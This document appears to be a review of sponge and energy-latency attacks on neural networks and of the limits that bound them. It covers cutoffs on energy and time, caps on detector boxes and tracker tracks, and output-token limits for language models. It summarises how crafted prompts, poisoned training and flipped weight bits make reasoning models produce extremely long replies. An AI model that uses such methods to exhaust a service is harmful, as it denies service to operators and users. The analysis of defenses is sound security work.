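# Worst-case limits on energy and time as a defense against sponge examples

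## Sponge examples and the cutoff proposed in 2021

A sponge example is an input designed to make a neural network use more energy or time than it would on ordinary inputs of the same size. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and presented these inputs as the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a computer system. Denial-of-service attacks make a system unavailable to its users, usually by flooding a network with traffic. With a sponge example, one well-formed request of modest length can keep a translation server busy for seconds or wear down a phone's battery. Researchers now use the wider term energy-latency attack for anything that makes a model or its host system run slowly or use more energy, whether it works through the inputs, the training data or the weights (the numbers that a network learns in training).

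Shumailov and colleagues ended their paper by briefly proposing a defense. Before a model goes into service, its operator measures how much energy and time ordinary inputs take and sets a limit. The operator then stops any inference (one run of a trained model on one input) that exceeds the limit. How much protection this gives depends first on why inputs of equal size take different amounts of energy and time.

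### Why equal-sized inputs differ in cost

Language models process text as tokens rather than characters. A common word is a single token, while a less common one is split into fragments. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which a common English vocabulary splits into four tokens. With one letter mistyped, the word is still 16 characters long but becomes seven tokens. A translation model writes its output one token at a time, and at every step it processes the whole input and everything it has written so far. It stops only when it emits an end-of-sequence token. An input that splits into many tokens and also delays the end-of-sequence token therefore increases both the energy used per step and the number of steps. Shumailov and colleagues describe the combined growth in energy as roughly quadratic.

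The other source of variation is activation sparsity. Many image networks pass their intermediate values (activations) through a function called ReLU, which turns every negative value into zero. Some specialized chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero or by compressing the zeros before moving data to and from memory. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving. This only matters on hardware that exploits zeros. Ordinary GPU routines generally do not skip them, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

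Both effects fit into one formula. The energy of an inference is power multiplied by time, and power has a static and a dynamic part. Static power is lost even when the circuit is idle, and it rises with temperature. Dynamic power is the product of the share of the circuit that is switching, its capacitance, the square of the supply voltage and the clock frequency. Someone who can only send inputs can directly raise two of these quantities, the time by adding tokens and the switching activity by reducing the number of zeros. They can also affect temperature and frequency indirectly, since a hot chip slows down. Memory traffic uses far more energy than arithmetic. Shumailov and colleagues assumed in their calculations that fetching one 32-bit value from main memory takes 1,950 picojoules and one multiplication takes 3.7.

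### What the attacks achieved

The experiments covered three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and weights. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can send queries and measure how much time or energy the answers take. A "blind" attacker cannot take these measurements and has to reuse sponge examples found on another model. For the first two, the experiments used a genetic algorithm, which builds each round of inputs from those that took the most time or energy in the previous round. For images, they also used a gradient-based search. The experiments took measurements on an Intel server processor and an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card, and estimated energy use on a simulated ASIC (a chip designed for one kind of task) that skips zeros.

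Sponge examples affected translation models most. With inputs of only 15 characters, white-box sponges multiplied the graphics card's energy use by about 28 to 31 on two English–German translators and by 26 on an English–Russian one, but by only 4.3 on an English–French one. Running time rose almost as steeply. In language understanding, the effect depended heavily on the task. Sponges of 50 characters roughly doubled the energy used to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, but multiplied it by more than 26 on the Winograd schema challenge, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to. Sponges also transferred to other models, though with much less effect. Those found on one English–German translator raised the energy use of three other translators to between 1.75 and 2.8 times the level for natural inputs, depending on the model and the hardware.

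The researchers also tested Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service whose internals they knew nothing about. They ran the search four times with inputs fixed at 50 characters, using only response times to guide it. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, while the worst inputs took 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. Some of these produced translations thousands of characters long. The researchers could not measure the energy used. They notified Microsoft and worked with it to have sponge examples added to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

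Sponge examples had much less effect on image classifiers. Preprocessing crops or scales every picture to one size, and the network then performs a fixed sequence of operations, so an attacker can raise energy use only by reducing the number of zeros in the computation. Across seven networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, sponge examples used 1 to 3% more energy than natural images in simulation. On a real processor, the increase for one small network was 1.5%, and it took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image to tell the two apart with confidence.

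### The cutoff, step by step

Under the 2021 proposal, the operator first runs natural inputs, meaning ones not crafted by an attacker, through the trained model and records the time or energy each inference uses. The operator then sets a cutoff based on these measurements. In service, the system stops any inference that reaches the cutoff and returns an error message to the user, so no single request can use more than the chosen amount, whatever it contains.

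Shumailov and colleagues thought a cutoff would often be enough to protect against battery drain, but not against attacks on real-time control, such as the vision system of a self-driving car. An error message doesn't tell the car what is in front of it, so such a system must be designed to cope with worst-case performance, with a fallback if necessary. As an example, they cited draft safety standards of the time, under which a confused vehicle would slow to a stop in its lane and alert the human driver.

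The 2021 paper and its appendices contain no experiment with a cutoff in place, no recommended value, and no count of the legitimate requests that a cutoff would refuse. Other researchers later tested related limits in camera systems. The paper's measurements still allow a rough calculation.

On the English–German translator from the 2016 WMT competition, with 15-character inputs, the graphics card used an average of 8,574 millijoules on natural text, 13,294 on random text and 238,677 on sponge examples. The amplification factor, the energy used on an attacked input divided by that used on a comparable natural one, is therefore about 28. If the operator sets the cutoff at three times the natural mean, or about 25,700 millijoules, the translator stops processing the average sponge after about a ninth of the energy it would otherwise use, and the factor falls to 3. The factor stays above 1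 because the card still uses energy up to the cutoff. Average random text, which takes 1.55 times as much energy as natural text, would still be translated, as would a milder sponge that an attacker had tuned to finish just under the limit.

That is a large improvement for very little machinery. The multiple of three, however, was an arbitrary choice.

### Why the threshold should follow the spread

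An operator cannot tell from a mean how far ordinary requests stray from it. Shumailov and colleagues also reported the standard deviation of their simulated energy figures. Because the simulator is deterministic, the variation comes from the inputs, not from measurement noise. The last two columns below are calculated from their numbers, all in millijoules.

| Task and input size | Natural (mean ± standard deviation) | Random mean | Sponge mean | Three times natural mean | Natural mean plus three standard deviations |
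|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical judgment, 15 | 505 ± 1 | 567 | 584 | 1,515 | 508 |
| Winograd schemas, 50 | 717 ± 224 | 5,093 | 10,192 | 2,151 | 1,388 |
| English–German (WMT16), 15 | 1,572 ± 302 | 2,476 | 48,446 | 4,715 | 2,477 |

A cutoff at three times the mean is useless for grammatical judgment, because the sponge example uses only 1.16 times as much energy as natural text. But energy use on natural text varies so little in this task that the sponge example lies more than 70 standard deviations above the mean, and a cutoff at 508 millijoules would catch it. For translation, a cutoff at 1.16 times the mean would lie less than one standard deviation above the mean for natural text and would probably reject many ordinary sentences.

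The choice of three standard deviations has no special justification either. For translation, it puts the cutoff almost exactly at the cost of the average random string, so plenty of random text would still get through. Costs that depend on output length may also have a long upper tail, which a standard deviation describes badly. An operator willing to refuse one natural request in a thousand can instead sort the measured costs of natural requests and set the cutoff so that only one in a thousand exceeds it. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

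Input size complicates the choice of cutoff. Natural Winograd inputs of 50 characters used 40% more energy than those of 15, and Azure accepted requests of up to 10,000 characters. A single cutoff for such a service has to allow for the longest legitimate document, so a 50-character sponge could use all of that allowance. Separate thresholds for different lengths would solve this, but the 2021 proposal does not discuss them. The profile may also not carry over between machines. In some black-box runs, energy and latency differed by up to a factor of 10 between two similarly configured servers.

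A cutoff can limit either time or energy. Time was the noisier measure in the 2021 experiments, but the energy tools lacked the resolution to follow a single image inference on a graphics card. Energy use can also rise with little change in time. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes an attack on spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses and whose chips spend energy mainly when a pulse occurs. Inputs tailored one by one raised the number of energy-consuming operations 1.5 to 2.6 times and left at least 98% of predictions unchanged. The attack was also designed to let the network reach its decision about as fast as before, so a time limit would not stop it. Applying one fixed pattern to every input added 9 to 24%. The paper converts these counts into energy with a published figure for Intel's Loihi chip and does not report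 measurements from a device. Still, on an always-on sensor, an extra 9% might well fit under a cutoff loose enough for natural variation, and it would recur at every inference, draining the battery in a case where a cutoff was supposed to be a sufficient defense.

### An observed maximum and a proven one

In their abstract, Shumailov and colleagues describe the defense as a move from average-case to worst-case analysis of energy, but a threshold profiled on natural inputs is not strictly a worst case. Gu and colleagues reserve that term for a proved or exhaustively characterized maximum, because most attack studies find inputs that use a lot of energy or time without showing that no input uses more. Engineers of real-time systems use a similarly strict notion, the worst-case execution time, which is a maximum running time they establish by analysis over all allowed inputs and machine states.

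A cutoff limits the energy and time one inference uses by ending it, even if the cutoff was based on a poor profile. But it doesn't guarantee an answer within that limit, as a proven maximum does. Protecting a battery requires only the limit, while a car's vision system needs the answer in time, so the paper's division between the two cases seems right.

"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" also took a step toward proving a worst-case limit for image networks. It used interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each activation over the whole range of possible images. If both bounds are zero, the activation is zero for every image. The share of remaining activations is a ceiling on density, the fraction of activations that are non-zero. In DenseNet-121, density was 80.4% on natural images and 82.6% on the densest sponges, against a ceiling of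 82.9%, so no image could be much denser than the sponges already found. In ResNet-50, the figures were 86.7%, 88.5% and 99.8%, which leaves a gap of about 11 percentage points between the densest sponges and the ceiling. Either undiscovered images fill that gap or the bound is loose, since interval methods do not check whether one image could make all those activations non-zero at once. It is unclear from these figures which explanation is right.

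The simulator also allows an upper bound on energy, though a cruder one than the bound on density. At worst, an input makes a zero-skipping chip use as much energy as one that skips nothing. Natural images on ResNet-18 used 87% of that maximum, so no image could raise simulated energy use by more than about 15%. For DenseNet-161, the largest possible increase is about 41%. A designer who provisions for the maximum does not need a profile, at least for this mechanism. The paper gives no comparable bound for translation models, whose energy use rises with output length and has a maximum only if someone caps the number of output tokens.

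### When the profile itself misleads

The quality of a profile depends on the inputs and the model used to produce it, and some ordinary photographs already act as sponges. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found that pictures with large flat areas of color, such as sky or open water, produce unusually few zeros. A network's early filters respond to patterns, so their outputs on a flat surface are all close to zero. The normalization step that follows shifts this narrow band of values up more often than down, and when it shifts up, ReLU lets the whole band through. On ResNet-18, the 100 densest photographs in the ImageNet validation set had an average density of 0.680 after ReLU, compared with 0.592 for the whole set and 0.668 for sponges from the genetic search. On the other six networks, the genetic sponges had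 the higher average density, by at most 0.038.

If the profile includes such photographs and the operator wants to serve them, the cutoff must be set at about the level sponge images reach, so it stops hardly any sponge images. If the profile leaves them out, the cutoff may refuse harmless pictures of the sky. The loss is small because the attack has little effect on image classifiers.

Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) left sponge examples out of the comparison of attacks in *The SkipSponge Attack*, explaining that the complete code was not public and that they had failed to reproduce the results. They worked on image models, so their failure casts doubt on the small effect of 1 to 3% and much less on the translation results. Müller and Quiring, however, re-implemented both image attacks and came close to the published densities, with average differences of 0.038 and 0.023, so the loss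 of zeros looks real. Its effect on a physical chip is less certain. Te Lintelo and colleagues point out that the zero-skipping accelerators cited in earlier sponge papers existed only as simulations, while Müller and Quiring cite a neural processor designed for Samsung's flagship phones.

Tampering with the model is the more serious problem. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced sponge poisoning, in which the attacker takes part in the training, for instance because the victim has outsourced it. For 5 to 15% of the training samples, the attacker adds a second objective that rewards the network for leaving fewer activations at zero. The resulting model keeps all or nearly all of its accuracy but uses more energy on every input. The worst case was a network that sorted photographs of faces. Its simulated energy use rose 1.57 times, and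 the chip's savings from skipping zeros almost vanished. Te Lintelo and colleagues achieved a smaller increase, 1.4 to 13.1%, by adjusting a trained model's biases (constants added inside each layer), using less than 1% of the training data.

Both groups considered a victim who monitors energy use. Cinà and colleagues noted that an attacker can weaken the second objective until the model meets the customer's specified maximum. They argued that a stricter maximum is hard to choose because clean models use anywhere from 63 to 77% of the full dense energy on natural inputs, depending on the network and the data. Te Lintelo and colleagues also described capping the energy use of their own attack to avoid detection.

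None of these papers examined how poisoning affects a cutoff of the 2021 kind, so what follows is an inference. An operator who profiles a model after it has been poisoned will record the inflated consumption as natural. The cutoff will then be set too high, and the extra consumption will pass as normal on every request. If the operator instead kept a threshold from a clean version of the same model, the defense could itself deny the service. With the face-sorting network, a limit at 1.5 times the clean mean would refuse the average legitimate request. Those refusals would at least reveal the tampering, but setting the threshold requires a trustworthy model, which a customer who outsourced the training to save money is unlikely to have.

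## Limits on boxes and tracks in camera systems

Sponge images barely affected the classifiers in the 2021 experiments. In a vehicle or a robot, however, the camera software has further stages after the neural network, and some of them do more work when the network reports more objects. An attacker who makes the network report thousands of nonexistent objects can slow the whole system. Most of the limits researchers have tested against this attack cap a count, which means the same on every device, whereas an operator has to set a time limit separately for each device.

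### How a detector and a tracker work

An object detector takes one frame and proposes boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. Many detectors, including most of the widely used YOLO family, propose several overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest, computes how much each pair overlaps, and keeps the most confident box in each cluster.

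Because NMS compares pairs of boxes, its running time grows roughly with the square of their number. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models this time as s(C² + BC), where C is the number of candidate boxes that go in, B is the number that come out, and s depends on the hardware. B cannot exceed C, so increasing B can at most double the time for a fixed C, while doubling C can quadruple it. With few candidates, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes.

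The tracker runs after NMS and gives each object an identity that persists across frames. It predicts where each object it already follows will be in the new frame, scores every pair of track and box in a table, and solves an assignment problem to match them. Each unmatched box starts a new track, while unmatched tracks stay in memory for a set number of frames in case the object reappears. With M tracks and N boxes, the table has M × N entries, and solving the assignment can take time proportional to the cube of the larger number. Because M depends on earlier frames, false boxes in one frame keep adding work in later ones.

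### Caps before and after NMS

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) described an early attack on NMS. It uses one fixed pattern that adds "phantom" boxes to any frame while preserving the detections of real objects, so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer. Chen and colleagues simplified the method to one goal, raising the confidence of as many boxes as possible. Their attack increased the median time per image from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for embedded use.

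Chen and colleagues also listed possible defenses without testing them. One was to cap the number of candidates that enter NMS, though they warned that a strict cap might make the model ignore some objects. Another was to limit execution time, but they were concerned that a single malicious image could use up the time allowed for its batch, causing the system to skip the remaining images.

These limits act at different points. An admission cap limits how many items enter a compute-intensive stage, which bounds that stage's work. An emission cap limits how many results leave a stage, which bounds the work of the next stage but not always that of the stage itself. A runtime guard stops or skips work after a set time, as the 2021 cutoff does. Ultralytics, a common software package for YOLO detectors, contains all three. Its max_nms setting admits at most 30,000 candidates to NMS, its max_det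 setting limits the output to 300 boxes by default, and a timer skips the rest of a batch that takes too long. The admission cap never takes effect in practice, because YOLOv5 produces at most about 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 about 8,000.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, tested whether such attacks matter outside the laboratory. Their evaluation framework, EVADE, covered the four NMS attacks with public code, 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three datasets and three defenses. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, so an attacker would have to know the exact target. The fixed patterns also failed when the dataset changed, even from one set of driving images to another. The researchers then timed NMS on synthetic boxes on each platform and compared the results with application budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On GPUs, NMS stayed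 within those budgets even with the most boxes the models could propose. On ordinary processors, NMS could take 2 seconds to process YOLOv5's proposals but took less than 500 milliseconds for YOLOv8's.

Whether the attacks cause missed deadlines depends a good deal on the time budget. Chen and colleagues measured average times of 52 to 62 milliseconds per attacked image on three desktop and server GPUs, which agrees with EVADE, but a camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves only 33 milliseconds for each. On the Jetson, the average was 230 milliseconds, which also exceeds a 100-millisecond budget. EVADE's evidence on transfer seems a stronger reason to doubt the attacks than the timings.

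One of the three defenses in EVADE lowered max_det from 300 to 10. Under attack, the number of boxes left after NMS fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, close to the 5 that natural images gave under the same cap. In their September 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues objected that this count does not measure the work NMS did. Ultralytics passes all the admitted candidates through NMS and only then shortens the list, so the count cannot exceed 10 however long NMS takes. NMS would do less work if it stopped after finding its tenth box. The cap does limit how many boxes the tracker receives per frame. Monteuuis and colleagues chose the value 10 to match the largest number of objects in individual test images, and on a crowded street it would discard real objects.

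The objection depends on the order of steps in the software, and the *Overload* measurements support it. Chen and colleagues varied how readily NMS merges boxes. At one setting, the median attacked image had 24,381 boxes after NMS and took 245 milliseconds; at another, it had 550 boxes and took 200 milliseconds. Part of that difference came from fewer candidates entering NMS, so shortening the list afterwards would save less than 45 milliseconds.

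An admission cap might work without being strict. The fastest attacked image in the same experiments produced 4,098 candidates for NMS and took 18.7 milliseconds in total, barely more than a natural image. The natural images listed beside it had at most 234 candidates, so a cap of 4,000 would have removed most of the delay on that device without affecting them. This is an estimate from a single image, and according to Gu and colleagues, nobody has measured NMS time under attack at different admission caps. A harder problem is that phantoms could still take the places of real objects, because the cap keeps the most confident candidates and the attack raises the confidence of false ones.

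In *Can't Slow Me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained the detector to suppress phantom boxes, which raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second on a newer Jetson. Such training reduces the slowdown from known attacks but sets no upper limit on processing time.

### Tracks that accumulate

Even a strict cap on boxes per frame leaves the tracker vulnerable. Suppose the detector passes on at most five boxes and the tracker keeps lost tracks for four frames. With two pedestrians in view, the tracker compares about 2 × 2 = 4 pairs. If an attacker fills all five places with phantom boxes in every frame, the pool of remembered tracks can grow to 20, and the tracker then compares 20 × 5 = 100 pairs, even though no frame exceeds the cap.

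*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack based on this principle, which creates phantom boxes that start new tracks and then finds those tracks again before they expire. On average, it slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 453.8 and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28.4, and it remained effective with a cap of 500 boxes per frame. The group's follow-up, *SlowPerception* (2024), used a projector to produce phantoms in a physical scene. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 99% from tracking and 1% from NMS.

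TrackShield limits how many tracks and boxes the tracker admits to each matching pass. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested it in ByteTrack, which matches boxes to tracks in three passes: first the confident boxes, then the less confident ones, and finally tracks too new to have been confirmed. They counted the tracks and boxes in each pass on natural video and set the caps at the 99th percentile, plus a 1% margin in the timing tests. The caps were 24 tracks and 20 boxes in the first pass, 4 and 19 in the second, and 2 and 4 in the third. The tracker therefore compares at most 480 + 76 + 8 = 564 pairs per frame, whatever the input contains. This proves a limit on the number of comparisons, but not on running time.

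The caps are always active. A separate monitor checks for unusual counts. When it finds them, it can limit new tracks to 15 per frame and, if the anomaly persists, delete tracks that are young, poorly matched or low in confidence.

The researchers ran SlowTrack against this system on a Jetson AGX Orin with street video from the MOT17 collection. Average tracking time was 3.27 milliseconds on natural frames and 139.90 under attack. The caps alone cut the time under attack to 12.62 milliseconds, and the full system cut it to 6.27. With the caps alone, the time can rise above that figure, because a track that the cap excludes may never expire in this version of ByteTrack. The pool therefore kept growing throughout the test, and every remembered track still needs some processing. The full system kept the pool small by deleting tracks.

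On natural video, the defense reduced tracking accuracy only slightly at its default setting. The standard accuracy score, which subtracts misses, false tracks and identity errors from 100, fell from 57.57 to 56.51. With a more sensitive monitor, it fell to 17.43 because the system kept deleting real tracks as soon as they appeared. The caps were set using the same video as the test, which makes these results look better than they would on other video. An operator who set the caps using video of a quiet road would probably lose more real objects on a busy one.

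With TrackShield running, the tracker was fast under attack but missed almost every object. The test video contains 12,075 labeled object positions. The tracker missed 3,860 of them without an attack, 8,263 under attack without a defense, and 12,047 (99.8%) under attack with TrackShield. The defense cut the number of false tracks from 189,508 to 36 at its default setting, but it also removed almost all the remaining real ones. Gu and colleagues tried a gentler deletion rule, and the tracker still missed more than 95% of the positions. They present TrackShield as a way to keep the tracker responsive, but on this evidence it should not count as preserving the tracker's usefulness.

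Some of the processing also happens before the caps apply. The researchers added per-pass caps and deletion to BoT-SORT-ReID, a tracker that runs a second neural network on every box to recognize objects by appearance. Tracking time under attack fell from 26.65 seconds per frame to 10.94. The recognition network took about 10.85 of the remaining seconds because it processes every box before the caps discard any.

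A cap placed between the detector and the tracker would cover that network as well. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested a cap that passes on only the most confident boxes, up to a chosen number. They used newer detectors that work without NMS. An attack can't slow these detectors, since they evaluate a fixed number of possible boxes, but it can still flood the tracker. With the detector RT-DETR and ByteTrack, a barely visible disturbance slowed the pipeline by 8%. A cap of ten boxes reduced the slowdown to 1% but discarded 58% of the detections in clean frames. With the lighter YOLO26, a cap of five reduced the slowdown from 17% to 3% and discarded a third of the clean-frame detections.

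That is a poor trade-off, because at this attack strength ByteTrack missed no 33-millisecond deadline even without a cap. Stronger, more visible disturbances slowed some pipelines more than thirteenfold and made every frame late. A cap might be worthwhile against those, but the researchers did not test it at that strength. They also did not check the discarded detections against labeled objects, so the share of real objects lost is unknown.

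### From a slow stage to a slow pipeline

A stage can become many times slower while the pipeline slows much less. If the stages run one after another and only one of them changes, the slowdown of the whole is

1 + f(A − 1)

where f is the stage's share of the normal time and A is its amplification factor. SlowTrack's averages of 453.8 for the stage and 28.4 for the pipeline would fit a tracker that normally takes about 6% of the time.

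The TrackShield results allow a closer check, but their columns measure different things. One gives the average time for the tracking stage alone, and another gives the average increase in pipeline latency relative to normal, so a value of 3.48 means that a frame took 4.48 times as long. A third gives the 99th percentile of frame times, which describes the slowest frames and cannot be combined with the averages. The normal average for the whole pipeline is missing, so it has to be inferred. Without a defense, the attack added 136.6 milliseconds of tracking time. If that accounts for the entire increase in latency, a normal frame takes about 39.3 milliseconds, and f is 3.27 divided by 39.3, or 8.3%.

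| Defense under attack | Tracking time (ms) | A | Slowdown from formula | Slowdown measured | Frames over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139.90 | 42.8 | 4.48 (used to infer f) | 4.48 | 100% |
| Monitor's measures only | 44.18 | 13.5 | 2.04 | 2.09 | 100% |
| Caps only | 12.62 | 3.9 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 79.6% |
| Full TrackShield | 6.27 | 1.9 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.7% |

The formula underestimates the time per frame by 2 to 3 milliseconds in every defended case. The attack apparently adds some work outside the tracker, perhaps in NMS, which the caps don't limit. With the caps alone, the formula predicts an average of 48.6 milliseconds per frame, just under the researchers' 50-millisecond deadline. The measured slowdown implies an average of about 51 milliseconds, and four in five frames missed the deadline.

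Gu and colleagues chose a deadline that the undisturbed pipeline could meet, because natural frames already took longer than 33 milliseconds on this device. The full system's average frame took about 45 milliseconds, so a slightly tighter deadline would have produced a miss rate far above 0.7%.

The formula also assumes that the tracker waits for the detector. In a system that tracks one frame while detecting objects in the next, a slow tracker reduces the frame rate only when it takes longer than the detector, and the tracker's time alone then determines the rate.

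### When the deadline passes

A runtime guard set at 50 milliseconds turns a late result into a missing one. The tracker's own predictions might bridge a single gap. In the undefended test, however, every attacked frame was late, so a guard would have returned nothing for as long as the attack lasted. The fallback recommended for real-time systems in 2021 therefore has to cover a long loss of camera tracks, not just an occasional missing frame. To keep driving through such a loss, a vehicle needs other sensors that the attack does not affect.

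The fallback also needs a reliable trigger. Gu and colleagues argue that timely but degraded output gives other parts of the vehicle a chance to respond, whereas a stalled tracker leaves them acting on old information. But a tracker that has lost 99.8% of the objects returns a nearly empty list on time, just as it would on an empty road. A guard's error message at least makes the failure clear. TrackShield could provide a similar warning, since at the default setting its caps removed candidates on every attacked frame but on only 11% of natural ones. Several capped frames in a row could trigger the fallback, although the researchers did not test this in a driving system.

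In a driving simulator, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that if a vehicle were programmed to stop safely, a similar delay would cause a loss of service instead of a collision. However, anyone who can trigger the delay could then stop the vehicle at will, and a car standing in a motorway lane is also a hazard.

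## Limits on output and reasoning in language models

A language model's workload grows with the length of its reply, just as a camera system's workload grows with the number of objects its detector reports. An attacker can influence the length of the reply through the prompt. The standard safeguard is an output-token limit, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate for one request. This limit is easy to enforce because the serving software only has to count tokens.

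### What the limit bounds

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the intermediate results for every token in accelerator memory, in what engineers call the KV cache. It then writes the reply token by token, like the translation models of 2021, and reads the cached results at every step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, express the length of a reply as

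min(C, K − I, S)

where C is the output-token limit, K is the context window (the number of tokens the model is built to handle at once, including the prompt), I is the length of the prompt, and S is the point at which the model would emit its end-of-sequence token. The attacks in this section increase S, which has no further effect once S exceeds either of the other two terms.

The context window is a less dependable limit than the token limit. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) attacked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and its replies averaged 2.7 times the length of its context window. In 46% of trials, only the token limit ended the reply.

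An output-token limit bounds the generation stage because it counts each step as the model performs it. A cap on a detector's final list of boxes, by contrast, leaves the earlier work unbounded. The output-token limit does not bound the first stage, in which the model processes the prompt. A 5,000-token prompt takes the same work to process whether the reply is limited to 10 tokens or 10,000. A long prompt also adds somewhat to the work of generating each token, since the model reads the prompt's cached results at each step. An operator who wants to bound the whole request therefore needs an input limit as well.

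### The largest possible amplification

If output is limited to C tokens and a typical reply is T tokens long, an attack can lengthen a reply by at most a factor of C/T. With typical replies of 300 tokens, a limit of 1,024 allows about 3.4 times the normal length, a limit of 4,096 about 14 times, and a limit of 32,768 about 109 times.

A simple model shows how the limit takes effect. It draws on a proof by Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*. Suppose that the model ends its reply with the same probability q at every step. The average length under a limit of C tokens is then

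(1 − (1 − q)^C) / q

With q at 1/300 and a limit of 4,096 tokens, the average output is 300 tokens. An attack that makes stopping a hundred times less likely would produce an average of 30,000 tokens without a limit, but about 3,830 with it. Suppressing the end-of-sequence token completely would add fewer than 300 tokens to that limited average.

These factors are ratios of token counts, not of time or energy. The model reads a longer cache for each later token, so time could in theory grow faster than length. In one of Miao and colleagues' tests, however, replies became 31.5 times as long but took only about 22 times as long to produce.

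Attacks of this kind need a gap between the length of a typical reply and the limit. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists two early examples that try to maximize the number of generation steps: NMTSloth (2022), which targets translation models, and Verbose Images (2024), which targets models that describe pictures in text. The gap can be too small to exploit. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) could not successfully attack many early language models, such as Llama 2, and attributed this to the models' inability to write long replies.

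### How close the attacks come to the limit

Li and colleagues limited replies to 4,096 tokens and tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They found 20-token prompts that made each model reach the limit. The search took about 10,000 tokens on four of the models and up to 100,000 on the others, and cost less than 50 cents per model. Because the limit cut the replies off, the experiment does not show how long they would have been without it.

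Other tests used looser limits. The final column of the table below is the limit divided by the natural length. The first four rows come from Miao and colleagues, who used school mathematics problems. The last two come from Liu and colleagues, with short factual questions from SimpleQA as the natural baseline. Those questions are not matched to the attack prompts in length, so the last two ratios are only a rough guide.

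| Attack | Model | Limit | Natural reply | Attacked reply | Factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatter Attack | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 16,384 | 424 | 13,346 | 31.5 | 38.7 |
| Chatter Attack | gpt-oss-20b | 16,384 | 253 | 1,980 | 7.8 | 64.8 |
| Engorgio | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 16,384 | 424 | 569 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
| OverThink, best variant | DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 16,384 | 424 | 851 | 2.0 | 38.7 |
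| OverThink | MiniMax-M2 | 32,768 | 947 | 31,498 | 33.3 | 34.6 |
| ReasoningBomb | Nemotron-3 Nano | 32,768 | 4,464 | 32,530 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

ReasoningBomb lengthened Nemotron's replies by only a modest factor because the model's ordinary replies are already long, but the average reply under attack came within 1% of the limit. On gpt-oss-20b, the Chatter Attack used only an eighth of the allowed output, so a limit of 8,192 tokens would probably have made little difference.

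The weak results for Engorgio and OverThink come from papers that present a rival attack. In addition, Engorgio was designed for attackers who know the model's weights. When Liu and colleagues sent its prompts to ten models without using that knowledge, the replies were shorter on average than those to SimpleQA questions. OverThink's effect ranged from 58 tokens on Kimi-K2 to 31,498 on MiniMax-M2.

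Newer models remain vulnerable, though the attack lengthens replies by a smaller factor on harder tasks. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a million-token context window, a version of the Chatter Attack that needs no access to the weights lengthened replies to school mathematics problems by a factor of about 12. On three harder benchmarks, where replies already averaged 1,900 to 6,000 tokens without the attack, the factor was between 2.6 and 3.2.

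Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 286.7 for ReasoningBomb, but this is the length of the reply divided by the length of the prompt. Problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, have a ratio of 97 without any attack.

### Poisoned data and altered weights

An attacker can also lengthen replies by changing the model. Poisoned training data can make the model less likely to emit the end-of-sequence token, and BitHydra (2025) has the same effect by flipping individual bits of the stored weights. Gu and colleagues treat these as different ways to exploit the same bottleneck. The output-token limit still holds because the serving software counts tokens independently of the model's weights.

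Like an energy cutoff, this limit will be too high if it is based on a model that is already poisoned. The limit is also stored in memory, where an attacker with access to the language server might change it. Gu and colleagues mention a similar attack that flips bits in the NMS parameters of an object detector. Poisoning can also use more energy and time than a malicious prompt that lengthens replies by the same factor, since it may lengthen the replies to every user.

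### Softer ways to shorten replies

Operators have several alternatives to cutting a reply off at a fixed length. The simplest is to instruct the model to be brief. Miao and colleagues tested two such instructions, CCoT and Chain of Draft, against the Chatter Attack on the small DeepSeek model. They also tested PD3F, which monitors the output budget and intervenes during generation. Their results on school mathematics follow.

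| Defense | Average reply under attack (tokens) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,346 | 70.4% |
| CCoT instruction | 7,809 | 25.3% |
| Chain of Draft instruction | 5,088 | 34.6% |
| PD3F | 6,698 | 55.9% |

All three shortened the replies, but even the best result was 12 times the natural length. The instructions also led to many fewer correct answers. PD3F preserved more correct answers than the instructions did, but still fewer than no defense. Miao and colleagues did not run the defenses on unattacked questions, so the effect on ordinary users is unknown.

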